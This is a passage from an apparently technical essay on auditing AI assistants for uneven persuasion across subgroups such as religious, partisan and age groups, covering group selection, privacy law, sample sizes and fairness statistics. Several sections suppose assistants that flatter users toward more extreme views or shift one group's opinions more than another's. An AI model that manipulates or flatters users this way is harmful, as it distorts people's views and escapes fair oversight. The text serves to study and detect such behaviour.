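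| | Divides the parties | Size | Could members object? | Ease of recording | Could a model infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | Strongly on abortion | 40% of Republicans, 21% of Democrats highly religious | Yes | Four questions, sensitive | Often |
| Age | Strongly on Israel, little on abortion | Large | Yes | Easy | Often |
| Independents who lean neither way | Outside both parties | 8–10% of adults | Yes, but nobody organises them | One follow-up question | Rarely |
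| Issue factions | By definition | On abortion, the minority is 36% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats | Yes | Two questions per issue, sensitive | Usually, once the issue comes up |
| Typology groups | Strongly | 7–18% of adults | Not as a group | 30 questions | Partly |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested how well assistants infer all of these traits from ordinary conversations.

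### Four ways to draw up the list

A short list of groups fixed in advance is the easiest to explain and the hardest to manipulate, because the developer cannot drop a group after seeing an awkward result. Each group can be large, so the estimates are fairly precise. However, the list contains only the divisions somebody thought of.

Auditors who test every combination of the recorded traits rely less on predicting which groups will matter. With five party categories, four age groups, three levels of religiosity, two genders and four racial groups, there are 480 cells. If the auditor also counts broader groups, such as all young women regardless of party, there are 1,799 groups besides the whole population (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,800, because each trait can also be left open). An audit of 10,000 people would have an average of about 21 in each cell, half of them in the control group, so almost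 any result in a single cell could be due to chance.

Kearns and colleagues proposed a statistical search for the worst-treated group. It can find a division nobody expected without having to estimate every group precisely. But it can also return a group such as "religious men over 50 who lean Republican and did not finish college", which is hard to explain and may not turn up again in new data. Someone still has to choose which traits to record.

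The fourth approach avoids groups altogether. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues studied deliberative polls this way, and deliberately left out demographic questions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, check whether people keep their rank order of opinion: if one person favoured a proposal more than another before the discussion, is that still so afterwards? The measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

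τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs,

leaving ties aside. It equals 1 if nobody overtakes anybody. In two polls covering 32 countries, people who had deliberated showed a lower τ than a control group on 97% and 93% of the questions.

Such a measure would spare a developer from asking about religion, but it gives the wrong signal in exactly the cases that matter here. Take the assistant that moves religious users up by 5 points and secular users down by 4 on public money for religious schools, and apply it to four people:

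| | Religious users, before → after | Secular users, before → after | Gap between the group averages | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious users start higher | 60, 70 → 65, 75 | 30, 40 → 26, 36 | 30 → 39 | 1 |
| Religious users start lower | 30, 40 → 35, 45 | 45, 55 → 41, 51 | 15 → 6 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the assistant moves the groups further apart without changing the rank order. In the second, it moves them closer together and one pair swaps places. τ also stays at 1 when everyone moves by the same amount, so an assistant could shift the whole population by 20 points without changing τ.

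A low τ isn't necessarily bad. Goyal and colleagues read reshuffling as a possible sign that people reconsidered their views after hearing arguments, and distinguish it from conformity or entrenchment. If τ drops sharply compared with the control group, something reordered people's opinions, and an auditor has reason to ask who moved but still needs to compare groups.

The best approach is probably to combine three methods. Auditors use a short, fixed list of groups to decide whether the assistant passes. They also search for unexpected disparities, which must then be confirmed on a second sample. Between audits, they use an easy-to-run measure that doesn't depend on groups to flag possible problems.

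### Who chooses, and how the choice can be partisan

A list of groups to audit can favour a party even if every name on it is neutral. Suppose an auditor splits Democrats into ten subgroups and Republicans into two, and tests each subgroup for unusual movement with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the auditor will get at least one false alarm among Democrats about 40% of the time and among Republicans about 10% of the time. A developer who corrects the assistant after every alarm would therefore adjust it on behalf of Democrats in about four times as many audits. The auditor would also find real gaps more easily in the party with more subgroups, as long as the subgroups are not too small.

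The definition of a group leaves just as much room for choice. On Pew's scale, 40% of Republicans are religious if that means a score of 7 or 8, but 86% are if it means anything above the lowest category. Other measures vary as widely. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* reports that 47% of adults call religion very important in their lives, 31% attend services weekly or nearly weekly, and 76% have some religious affiliation. A broad definition combines devout people with those who rarely attend services, so a gap that affects only the devout looks smaller in the group's average.

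People still have to make these choices when they use a statistical method. Pew Research Center (2026) says its analysts tested many sets of questions before settling on the 30 behind the typology, looking for a good fit and for groups that were "substantively meaningful". Choosing groups this way is reasonable for describing the public, but if auditors used the same groups to decide which kinds of influence counted as unfair, both parties would want a say in which groups are meaningful.

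No law or standard specifies who should draw up the list of groups to audit for an assistant with a civic reward. The developer has the data, but also an interest in passing the audit. A government regulator would have more authority, but would answer to whichever party was in power. One workable arrangement is to let people from both parties and from neither nominate groups, and to have an outside body apply the published criteria to all nominations. That body could require the same subdivisions in each party, so that an audit of religious Republicans always comes with one of religious Democrats. It should also publish the groups it rejected, with reasons, because bias in the list is much easier to spot from the groups left out.

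### Whether equal movement is the right goal

All of this assumes that groups should move equally, but an honest assistant should move people more if they start out misinformed. Suppose 40% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's hold a false belief about how officials count postal votes. An assistant that explains the procedure moves the misinformed by 10 points and leaves everyone else unmoved. The parties then move by an average of 4 points and 2 points, so the assistant fails a rule of equal signed movement even though it told everyone the truth. To pass, it would have to explain less to one side or push people who were already right.

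The objection is sound for questions with a known answer, and equal movement is hard to defend there. A better rule for such questions is conditional balance, which requires equal movement among people with the same starting view. For any two groups g and h and any starting view v,

movement of g among people who start at v = movement of h among people who start at v.

The auditor compares religious with secular people among those who held the false belief, and separately among those who didn't. Each comparison needs a control group with the same starting view, because how far extreme answers drift toward the middle depends on where people start. In the postal votes example, the assistant passes because misinformed people move by 10 points and informed people by 0, whatever their party. Conditional balance also accounts for the limits of the scale, since someone who already trusts the count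 completely cannot trust it more.

Conditional balance permits too much on questions of value. An assistant might move every opponent of legal abortion 10 points toward supporting it and leave supporters alone. According to Mitchell, 74% of White evangelical Protestants and 16% of religiously unaffiliated Americans are opponents, so the evangelicals would move by an average of 7.4 points and the unaffiliated by 1.6. The assistant would still satisfy conditional balance, because opponents move equally whatever their religion, even though it treats one side of a moral dispute as an error to correct.

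A party-balance rule would catch this particular case, because Republicans would move by 6.3 points and Democrats by 1.5. Using both rules together closes the gap only if there are just two starting views. Suppose there are three, held by different shares of each party:

| Starting view | Republicans | Democrats | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 40% | 10% | +4 |
| Mixed | 40% | 40% | −6 |
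| In favour | 20% | 50% | +4 |

The average shift in each party is zero, and everyone with the same starting view moves equally. The assistant therefore satisfies both rules, even though it pushes people with mixed views 6 points in one direction and everyone else 4 points in the other.

An assistant that flatters users can also satisfy conditional balance. Suppose it moves everyone who starts above the midpoint of a scale up by 3 points and everyone who starts below it down by 3. If 80% of religious users and 20% of secular users start above the midpoint, each conversation widens the gap between the groups' average views by 3.6 points. After five conversations the gap has grown by 18 points, provided nobody has reached the end of the scale. An audit after each conversation would still find that religious and secular users with the same starting view moved equally, because it takes users'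 latest views as the new starting point.

Adding more conditions would not solve this problem. An auditor could also match people by how much they care about an issue, how far they trust AI and what news they follow, but each match would make the measured gap a little smaller. If religious people learn less from the assistant because they trust it less, comparing them only with people who trust it equally hides the problem that the developer ought to fix.

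Conditional balance should therefore apply only to factual questions whose answers the auditor has established beforehand, and only to movement toward the correct answer. On questions of value, the audit should compare whole groups and factions without adjustment. Some questions mix fact and value, such as whether a policy reduces crime, since people disagree about which crimes and costs to count. For mixed questions, the auditor can report the gap with and without adjusting for starting views, and let readers judge whether those views excuse the difference.

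### The cost of recording religion and political opinion

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, and people may have good reasons to keep that private. A list linking names to religion or views on abortion could lead to someone losing their job, or to something worse if a hostile government obtained it.

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts political opinions and religious beliefs among the special categories of data, along with health and ethnic origin. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait has the same protection. A developer who ran a classifier over conversations to estimate which users were religious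 would therefore probably be processing special-category data too.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and only if other data would not be enough. The Act classifies systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. It is unclear whether an assistant rewarded for warmth between parties would count as high-risk.

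American law is looser and more varied. California and Virginia list religious beliefs as sensitive data but not party, and voter rolls in many states show party registration. An American auditor can therefore record party more easily than religion, which may be one reason balance rules cover only party. European law treats both as special-category data, because party preference is a political opinion. A developer in Europe already needs such data for a party-balance rule, so adding religion does not raise a new kind of legal problem.

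An audit can avoid most of the privacy risk by using paid volunteers instead of ordinary users' data. The developer pays people who consent to questions about religion and politics and then talk to the assistant. A survey firm keeps their answers, the developer keeps the conversations, and the firm returns only group averages. This costs more than analysing logs, and people who agree to such questions may differ from those who refuse. The separation also keeps the people who train the model from having a dataset that matches religion to conversations. They should not have one, because a company could use it to teach an assistant to recognise religious users.

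Using a proxy such as age avoids asking users about religion, but real proxies are much weaker than the one in the earlier example, in which 70% of older users and 30% of younger ones were religious. Gallup found that 37% of adults aged 65 and over attend religious services weekly or nearly weekly, compared with 25% of those under 30. If an assistant's effect depends only on attendance, comparing these age groups would show only 12% of the gap between regular attenders and everyone else, because their attendance rates differ by 12 percentage points. A true gap of 12 points would appear as 1.4 points, which most audits could not distinguish from noise.

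Party is no better as a proxy for religiosity, even though Republicans are nearly twice as likely as Democrats to be highly religious. The party-balance rule has already made the party averages equal, so comparing them cannot reveal a religious gap. Race is a stronger proxy among Democrats. The shares of highly religious people among Black and White Democrats differ by 32 percentage points, so comparing the two groups would show about a third of any gap between highly religious and other Democrats. But the auditor could not tell whether religion or race had caused the difference.

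A proxy can therefore raise an alarm and help decide where to spend money on a proper survey, but it can't clear an assistant.

### A minimum list for the United States

The criteria and the figures above support six entries for an American audit:

- Party in five categories, from Democrats through people who lean neither way to Republicans.
- Religiosity in three levels, using Pew's four questions with the two middle categories merged.
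- Age in four groups: under 30, 30 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over.
- Race and ethnicity, mainly because religiosity and ideology vary so much by race among Democrats.
- Gender, which costs almost nothing to record and which has already shown a difference in persuasion, in the experiment with AI phone calls by Busby and colleagues.
- Issue factions on every issue that the reward covers or the assistant is likely to affect, divided by whether people call the issue important to them.

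The auditor should examine each entry after the first among all users and then separately within each party, counting leaners. With four racial groups and four combinations of view and importance, this comes to 56 groups for a single issue:

5 + 3 × (3 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 4) = 56.

That number is manageable, but some of the groups will be too small at first. Black Republicans are about 1% of adults, and Democrats who oppose legal abortion are about 7%, before any division by importance. The usual solution is to recruit extra members of small groups and weight the results accordingly. Pew Research Center did this for Jews, Muslims and Latter-day Saints, adding 2,483 respondents, but still had too few Muslims to compare by age. For groups this small, an auditor can pool data from several rounds, or run a separate study when there is a specific reason for concern.

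Typology groups are not on the list of groups to audit, but they are worth using once, at the start, to check for divisions within a party that the simpler traits do not capture.

The party entry has to change most in a country with many parties. Seven German parties and three levels of religiosity make 21 combinations, and some of these groups would be small. If a party had 5% of the vote and a fifth of its supporters were devout, those devout supporters would make up 1% of users. The auditor could compare each party separately but look for religious or age differences only within larger blocs, such as the parties of the left, the centre and the right. Someone then has to assign each party to a bloc, which is as political a decision as the choice of groups. People who do not vote need their own category, as do Americans who lean toward neither party.

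Other groups to audit depend on what divides the country. In Belgium the auditor would add language groups, and in Spain, regional ones. In Northern Ireland, whether someone comes from a Protestant or a Catholic background may matter more than how often they go to church. Issue factions are the easiest groups to use across countries, because they require no assumption about how parties or religions align. An auditor in any country can ask people where they stand on an issue and how much they care about it, then check whether the assistant changed one side's views more than the other's.

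## Running the audit

Besides a list of groups, the auditor needs a rule for how far a group's movement may differ from everyone else's. Kearns and colleagues wrote such a rule for classifiers, and it works for attitudes with one substitution. Getting reliable numbers to put into the rule is harder than adapting it.

### The size-weighted gap

For a classifier, Kearns and colleagues require every group g in the subgroup class G to satisfy

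share of g × |acceptance rate of g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

The vertical bars denote absolute value, and γ is a tolerance fixed in advance. In the race and gender example, black men make up 25% of the population, and the classifier accepts all of them but only half of people overall, so they score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Men, women, black people and white people each score 0. The classifier therefore passes if G contains only those four groups, but fails at any tolerance below 0.125 if G also contains combinations of race and gender.

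For an assistant, movement replaces the acceptance rate:

share of g × |movement of g − average movement| ≤ γ.

The left-hand side is the size-weighted gap, in points. In the example about public money for religious schools, the average movement was 0, and religious users, 45% of the total, moved by +5.0. Their size-weighted gap is 0.45 × 5.0 = 2.25 points. The gap for secular users is 0.55 × 4.1, also about 2.25. A group and its complement always have the same size-weighted gap, because their deviations from the average cancel out when weighted by size.

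If every user belongs to one of two parties, the party-balance rule, which requires equal signed movement, is the same as this rule with only two groups in G and a tolerance of 0. The remedy for fairness gerrymandering is to add more groups to G.

This rule, like equal signed movement between the parties, sets no limit on movement that everyone shares. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a more flexible definition that measures each group's distance from a target. For policy positions, an auditor could set the target to zero movement and so limit how far the assistant moves any group.

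G cannot contain every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Likewise, any assistant whose effects vary is unfair to "the people it moved more than average". Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict G to groups that can be simply defined by recorded traits. A group can be a conjunction, such as "religious and under 30", or a halfspace, which gives each trait a number of points and includes everyone whose total passes a cutoff.

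### Collecting the data

The auditor surveys participants' traits and attitudes before anyone talks to the assistant, because a conversation may change how people describe themselves. Suppose the assistant leads some lukewarm Republicans to call themselves independents. If the auditor asked about party only afterwards, the remaining Republicans who had used the assistant would look more committed than those in the control group, even if nobody had become more committed.

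The auditor then randomly assigns each participant to the assistant or to a control conversation on an unrelated subject. Ideally, the auditor does this separately within each listed group, so that half of the religious Democrats, for example, end up in each condition.

Afterwards, everyone answers the attitude questions again, including people who left the conversation early. If the assistant irritates religious users and the most irritated ones drop out of the data, those who remain will look content. The auditor analyses each issue separately because attitude shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined index.

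Finally, the auditor splits the participants at random into two halves, searches one half for the group with the largest size-weighted gap, and measures that group's gap again in the other half. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call this approach "honest". Without the second measurement, the auditor would almost always overstate the gap, because the search selects groups partly for real gaps and partly for gaps due to chance.

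If 100 separate groups all moved equally, the largest apparent gap among them would typically be about 2.7 standard errors, where a standard error is the usual size of a chance deviation. That exceeds the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. In the second half of the data, the same group's gap would be zero on average.

Splitting the data makes both steps less precise, so the auditor should split it only when necessary. The auditor chose the groups on the fixed list before seeing any results, so those groups can be tested on the whole sample.

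### The search as a classification problem

To let a computer search for the people the assistant moved most, the audit uses a score that estimates how far each participant moved, since nobody can observe this directly. The score is very noisy for one person but correct on average.

Let T be 1 for people who talked to the assistant and 0 for the control group, let p be the probability of being assigned to the assistant, and let m be the change in a person's attitude between the two surveys. The score is

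s = m(T − p) / (p(1 − p)).

This score equals m/p for someone who talked to the assistant and −m/(1 − p) for someone in the control group. Because a fraction p of people talked to the assistant and 1 − p did not, these factors cancel in the average. The average score is therefore the average change with the assistant minus the average change in the control group, which is the definition of movement. With an even split, the scores are 2m and −2m. If Democrats who used the assistant warmed by 3 degrees and those in the control group by 1, their scores average 6 and −2, and the mean of these is the correct movement, 2 degrees.

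Now let r be a person's score minus the average score of all participants. The size-weighted gap of a group is the sum of r over its members, ignoring the sign, divided by the total number of participants. To make the sum as large as possible, a group should include people with a positive r and leave out people with a negative one. This is a classification problem in which the correct label is "in" or "out" and each mistake costs the size of r. Four people are enough to show how it works:

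| | Change m | Score s | r | Correct label | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, assistant | +5 | 10 | +9 | In | 9 |
| Religious, control | +1 | −2 | −3 | Out | 3 |
| Secular, assistant | −1 | −2 | −3 | Out | 3 |
| Secular, control | +1 | −2 | −3 | Out | 3 |

The group "religious" misclassifies only the second person, for a weighted error of 3, while the group "secular" misclassifies the other three, for a weighted error of 15. The religious group's size-weighted gap is (9 − 3)/4 = 1.5 points. We get the same answer directly, since religious people are half of the group of four and moved by 4 points on average, 3 more than the overall average of 1, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Running the search again with all signs reversed finds the group that moved furthest below the average.

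Economists use the same method to decide who should receive a treatment. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) describes the best assignment rules as optimal classifiers with weighted errors. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) used data on 19,170 people and 28 characteristics to look for those who would benefit most from a Californian job programme. They prove that the chosen rule falls short of the best rule in its class by order √(d/n), where n is the number of people and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. Quadrupling the number of people therefore halves the shortfall, while doubling d means twice as many people are needed to keep the shortfall the same.

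The simple score is accurate only if the share of a group that talked to the assistant is exactly p, a weakness that Athey and Imbens describe as inefficiency. Suppose that news between the surveys raises everyone's answers by 5 points, the assistant has no effect, and 60 of a group's 100 members happened to be assigned to the assistant. Those 60 score 10 and the other 40 score −10, so the group appears to have moved by 2 points.

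Assigning people separately within each listed group prevents this for those groups. For other groups, Athey and Wager use a "doubly robust" score, which predicts each person's answer with and without the treatment, then applies the weights only to the prediction error. In the example, a prediction that everyone would rise by 5 points leaves no error to weight, so the false movement disappears.

### Why a search can miss the worst group

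A computer can check all 1,799 groups counted earlier for the five traits in moments. With 30 yes-or-no traits, there are about 200 trillion groups, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait.

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching such a class is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for a good rule in a class without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. "Weak" means that if some rule beats coin-flipping by a clear margin, the learner only has to find one that beats coin-flipping by a smaller margin.

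The connection is easiest to see for a classifier that accepts half of all people. Pick a group with an above-average acceptance rate, and guess that the classifier accepts its members and rejects everyone else. It follows from a formula in Hsu and colleagues that this guess is correct with probability

1/2 + 2 × (size-weighted gap).

For black men the gap is 0.125, so the guess should be right 75% of the time, and it is, because it fails only for white women. Finding a group with a large gap is the same task as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions.

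Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can run this audit quickly on every dataset, even for classes as simple as conjunctions and halfspaces. Auditing how far an assistant moves people is at least as hard in the worst case, because yes-or-no decisions are the special case in which each person moves by either 0 or 1 point. The obstacle is computing time rather than the amount of data. Kearns and colleagues note that doubling the number of traits squares the number of groups but only doubles the sample needed for a given precision.

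The worst case may never arise in practice. Logistic regression, neural networks and similar methods often learn rules from real data that are intractable to learn in theory. The equivalence also holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can predict a classifier's decisions on a dataset can also audit the classifier there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search the halfspaces over 18 attributes in a dataset on crime in American communities.

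If such a method finds a badly treated group, anyone can check the result by calculating the group's gap. But the method may also miss the worst group and find nothing. Hsu and colleagues stress that linear regression is not guaranteed to find it. Commercial optimisation software can also wrongly report that no such group exists, because of some of the shortcuts it uses for speed. A search that finds nothing therefore does not prove fairness, especially since some traits may not have been recorded.

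Hsu and colleagues also asked whether auditing becomes easier when people's traits follow a bell curve. They found an efficient method for halfspaces that contain exactly half of the population. When halfspaces can be any size, they proved that no efficient method can guarantee a useful answer, even about whether an unfair group exists, if a widely used cryptographic assumption holds. Their proof uses a classifier that accepts and rejects people in alternating narrow stripes along a hidden direction, so its decisions look random to anyone who does not know that direction.

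Neither result changes much for an assistant. Traits such as religion and gender do not follow a bell curve, and the groups that most need protection are much smaller than half the population. However, an assistant is unlikely to produce hidden stripes by accident.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies predictors that must be correct on average at every predicted value and in every group. Estimating how far a given predictor falls short of this standard can take more computation than training a new one that meets it.

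These results are another reason to base the verdict on a short, fixed list of groups, which a computer can check completely. The auditor should publish G with the result, because readers can't interpret "no large gap" without knowing which groups the audit covered.

### Predicting movement in every subgroup

An auditor can also build a model that predicts movement from people's traits and correct it until it is accurate for every group in G. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, do this for treatment effects in general. A prediction is multi-accurate if, for every group,

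share of the group × |average prediction error in the group| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. Applied to an assistant, their method would first fit one model to the attitude changes of people who talked to it and another to those of the control group. It would then take fresh data, use a regression to find the kind of people for whom a model's errors are largest, adjust the predictions for them, and repeat until every group meets the condition. Subtracting the control model's prediction from the other one gives the predicted movement. Its size-weighted error is at most 2α for every group.

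The main benefit is that the results carry over to a different population, which matters because paid volunteers differ from ordinary users. In the example about religious schools, if only 30% of the volunteers are religious, compared with 45% of users, the volunteers would move by about −1.4 points on average, although the true average among users is 0. A model that is accurate for both religious and non-religious people gives the correct average for users once the auditor enters the users' shares. Kern and colleagues prove that this also works for populations nobody anticipated, as long as the class is rich enough to describe how those populations differ from the volunteers.

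The method held up well when the population changed, in tests on simulated data and on medical data from the Women's Health Initiative. The paper does not recommend it as a replacement for specialised methods when the population stays the same, because those methods can use the data more efficiently. The guarantee is weak for small groups. With α = 0.1 points, the predicted movement of a group that makes up 2% of users could still be wrong by 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 points.

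### How many people an audit needs

The sample size depends mostly on how small a difference the audit has to detect. Suppose that people's attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, half of the participants talk to the assistant, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
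| An average movement of 2 points among all users | 3,100 |
| A 2-point gap between two groups of equal size | 12,600 |
| A 2-point gap between a 10% group and everyone else | 34,900 |

The first figure comes from the formula

people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)².

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, and the 4 comes from the even split between the assistant and control groups. Detecting a gap between a group and everyone else requires dividing the result by share × (1 − share). This divisor is 0.25 for two equal groups, which makes the sample four times as large, and 0.09 for a 10% group, which makes it about eleven times as large.

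By this standard, most existing experiments are too small. DeliberationBench and the eight-week study of covert persuasion could both detect an average shift of 2 points but would usually miss a 2-point gap between groups. If each participant discusses only one issue, each issue needs its own full sample, so an audit of 20 issues would need about 250,000 people to detect 2-point gaps between groups of equal size.

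An auditor can reduce the required sample in several ways. Detecting only gaps of 4 points or more takes a quarter as many people. Asking several questions about each issue makes the answers less noisy, and if this lowers the standard deviation from 20 to 14, the sample can be half as large. Recruiting extra members of a small group helps more. If the 10% group makes up half of the sample, the required number falls from 34,900 to 12,600.

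Testing a group found by the search takes more participants than testing one on the fixed list, because only half of the participants are available for the test. Confirming a 2-point gap between two groups of equal size would take about 25,000 people in total.

### Testing many groups at once

The minimum list for the United States contains 56 groups for a single issue. If the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the audit will produce an average of 2.8 false alarms even when the assistant treats everyone equally. With 20 issues, the average rises to 56 false alarms.

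The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 56 tests then requires a p-value below 0.0009, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. The stricter threshold increases the sample needed to detect a 2-point gap between equal groups from 12,600 to about 27,700.

A less demanding correction limits the expected proportion of flagged groups that are false alarms. Cherian and Candès use it, as does *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). In the standard procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected proportion at or below 10%, the auditor compares the smallest of 56 p-values with 0.1/56 = 0.0018, the next with twice that, the next with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its threshold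 and flags that group and all those before it.

Cherian and Candès demonstrated this on COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending. They used data on 6,781 people to audit 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated high-risk) was more than 5 percentage points above average. They accept that they will flag some groups wrongly, because they consider it worse to certify an unfair model as fair.

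Certification therefore uses a stricter method, with margins of error that hold for all groups at once. The computer draws a random sample from the data, with replacement, and records the largest error across all groups. It repeats this many times, then sets the margins at the error that only 5% of the repetitions exceed. Because every repetition includes all the groups, the method accounts for the overlap between religious people and religious Republicans, which Bonferroni's correction ignores.

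Such margins can be narrow for size-weighted gaps. With 12,600 people and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of a size-weighted gap is at most about 0.18 points. Even with Bonferroni's correction, the margin for each of the 56 groups is no more than 0.6 points. If the largest measured gap is 0.3, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that no group on the list has a size-weighted gap above 0.9. Checking every group on a short list can therefore provide evidence of fairness that a failed search through trillions of groups cannot.

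Statistical significance is a poor test of whether a gap matters. With about 560,000 participants, an audit would usually detect a gap of 0.3 points between two groups of equal size, which few people would consider unfair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, instead of whether it differs from zero. The auditor calculates a lower limit for the true gap and reports a violation if that limit is above the tolerance. If the limit is between zero and the tolerance, the gap is real, but there is not enough evidence that it is unacceptable.

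Tang and colleagues offer separate tests for two purposes. "Violation certification" keeps false accusations rare, so it suits a formal verdict on an assistant. "Sensitivity screening" misses fewer violations but produces more false alarms, so it suits monitoring between audits. When an auditor tests several groups together, Tang and colleagues prove that the certification test controls false flags only for groups that do not overlap. An audit that covers religious people, Republicans and religious Republicans does not meet that condition.

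### The blind spot for small groups

An assistant could move 2% of its users 30 points away from the average, and their size-weighted gap would be 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. The religious users, who moved by 5 points, had a gap of 2.25 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the audit would flag the shift among religious users but miss the larger shift in the smaller group.

A tolerance of 1 point allows a group that makes up half of the users to differ from the average by 2 points, a 10% group by 10 points and a 2% group by 50 points. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that some groups get no protection at all. An acceptance rate cannot differ from the average by more than 100 points, so a tolerance of 1 point places no limit on how a classifier treats a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. The problem is worse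 for attitudes, which seldom move far. If no group differs from the average by more than 10 points, the same tolerance leaves every group below 10% unprotected.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that a rule that takes group size into account gives less weight to the minorities who often suffer most from discrimination. They acknowledge that a utilitarian could defend it, because harm to a large group affects more people. Kearns and colleagues had a statistical reason for including group size, since estimates for tiny groups are unreliable.

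That reason does not justify ignoring a 30-point shift. An audit of 12,600 people would include about 250 members of the 2% group, and the standard error of their movement would be about 2.5 points. A 30-point shift would be roughly 12 standard errors from zero, which is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it would still be ignored under the rule.

Himmelreich and colleagues also identify a perverse incentive. If "share" means the group's share of the data, collecting more data about a minority makes the model look less fair. A gap of 70 percentage points scores 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. An audit that recruits extra members of small groups would have this problem, so it should always use a group's share of actual users.

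The most direct remedy is to drop the weight and compare the groups' movements as they are. Foulds and colleagues point out that this gives up the guarantee that results from a sample hold for the whole population. A group with ten members can easily appear to have moved 20 points by chance. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports both weighted and unweighted measures, so readers can see a small group's error as well as its contribution to the total.

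Foulds and colleagues compare ratios instead. Their rule, differential fairness, requires any two groups to have similar probabilities of each outcome, and a ratio of probabilities does not depend on group size. Ratios work badly for movement, which can be zero or negative. Movements of 0.1 and 0.4 points have a ratio of 4 although the difference is trivial, and movements of +5 and −5 have a ratio of −1, which has no meaning under this rule.

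Another approach is to pull noisy estimates toward the average. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) mentions a version for classifiers that starts with a prior assumption about each group and updates it with the data. Suppose an auditor expects the true gaps between groups to have a standard deviation of 2 points. A 30-point gap measured with a standard error of 2.5 points would then shrink to about 12 points. This prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but it also understates the rare extreme gap that the auditor most needs to find.

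A compromise is to weight by the square root of the group's share. The standard error of a group's movement is roughly proportional to one divided by that square root, so this weighting ranks groups by the strength of the evidence. The small group now ranks first, because the 2% group scores √0.02 × 30 = 4.2 and the religious users score √0.45 × 5 = 3.4. The search is no longer a single classification problem, but Hsu and colleagues get around this by searching separately among groups of each size. Every weighting ranks groups of equal size in the same order.

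Himmelreich and colleagues propose shifting the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes a model is fair to a group until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes it is unfair. Suppose the auditor allows each group to differ from the average by 5 points. With a sample of 250 people from a small group, the one-sided margin of error is about 4.2 points. The optimist objects only if the measured gap is above 9.2 points, while the pessimist approves the assistant only if the gap is below 0.8. With 1,000 people, the thresholds become 7.1 and 2.9. Under the pessimist's rule, a developer whose assistant really is fair has a reason to collect more data about minorities, which removes the perverse incentive.

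Their original tests check whether a model works well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all groups. This standard suits an attitude such as warmth toward opponents, where an auditor could require that no group become colder. It does not suit policy positions, because no amount of movement on abortion counts as "enough".

| Approach | Result for a 2% group that is 30 points from the average | Main drawback |
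|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted gap, tolerance of 1 point | Passes with 0.6 | Ignores small groups |
| Unweighted gap | Fails with 30 | Many false alarms about tiny groups |
| Estimates pulled toward the average | Gap reported as about 12 | Plays down extreme cases |
| Square-root weighting | Ranks above the religious users | Separate search for each group size |
| Pessimist's test | Fails | Needs many members of every group |

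The size-weighted gap is still useful for finding broad divisions, such as the one between religious and secular users. For small groups on the fixed list, the auditor should report the unweighted gap with its margin of error and apply the pessimist's test, at least when the assistant's reward encourages it to change attitudes. This costs less than the sample sizes for small groups suggest, because the margin depends on how many members take part, not on their share of all users. A one-sided margin of 4 points takes about 270 members whether the group makes up 20% of users or 0.2%, though for the smaller group the main expense is finding those members.

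## Adding subgroup limits to training

When an audit finds that an assistant shifts religious users' views less than secular users' views, a developer who closes that gap by hand may open another. Kearns and colleagues therefore built the audit into training, so the search for the worst-treated group runs again after every correction.

### The game between learner and auditor

"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" describes training as a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. The learner produces a model, and the auditor searches the subgroup class for the group with the largest size-weighted gap. If that gap exceeds the tolerance γ, the auditor adds a penalty for the gap to the learner's score. The learner then produces a new model, and the rounds repeat until neither program can improve its result by much.

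In the original version, the learner tries to make few errors. With a civic reward, it would try to achieve a large average movement. Let a group's shortfall be

shortfall of g = share of g × (average movement − movement of g).

If a group moves more than average, everyone outside it has a shortfall of the same size, so limits on the shortfalls of all groups and their complements cover gaps in both directions. The learner tries to maximise

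average movement − sum over all groups of λ_g × (shortfall of g − γ),

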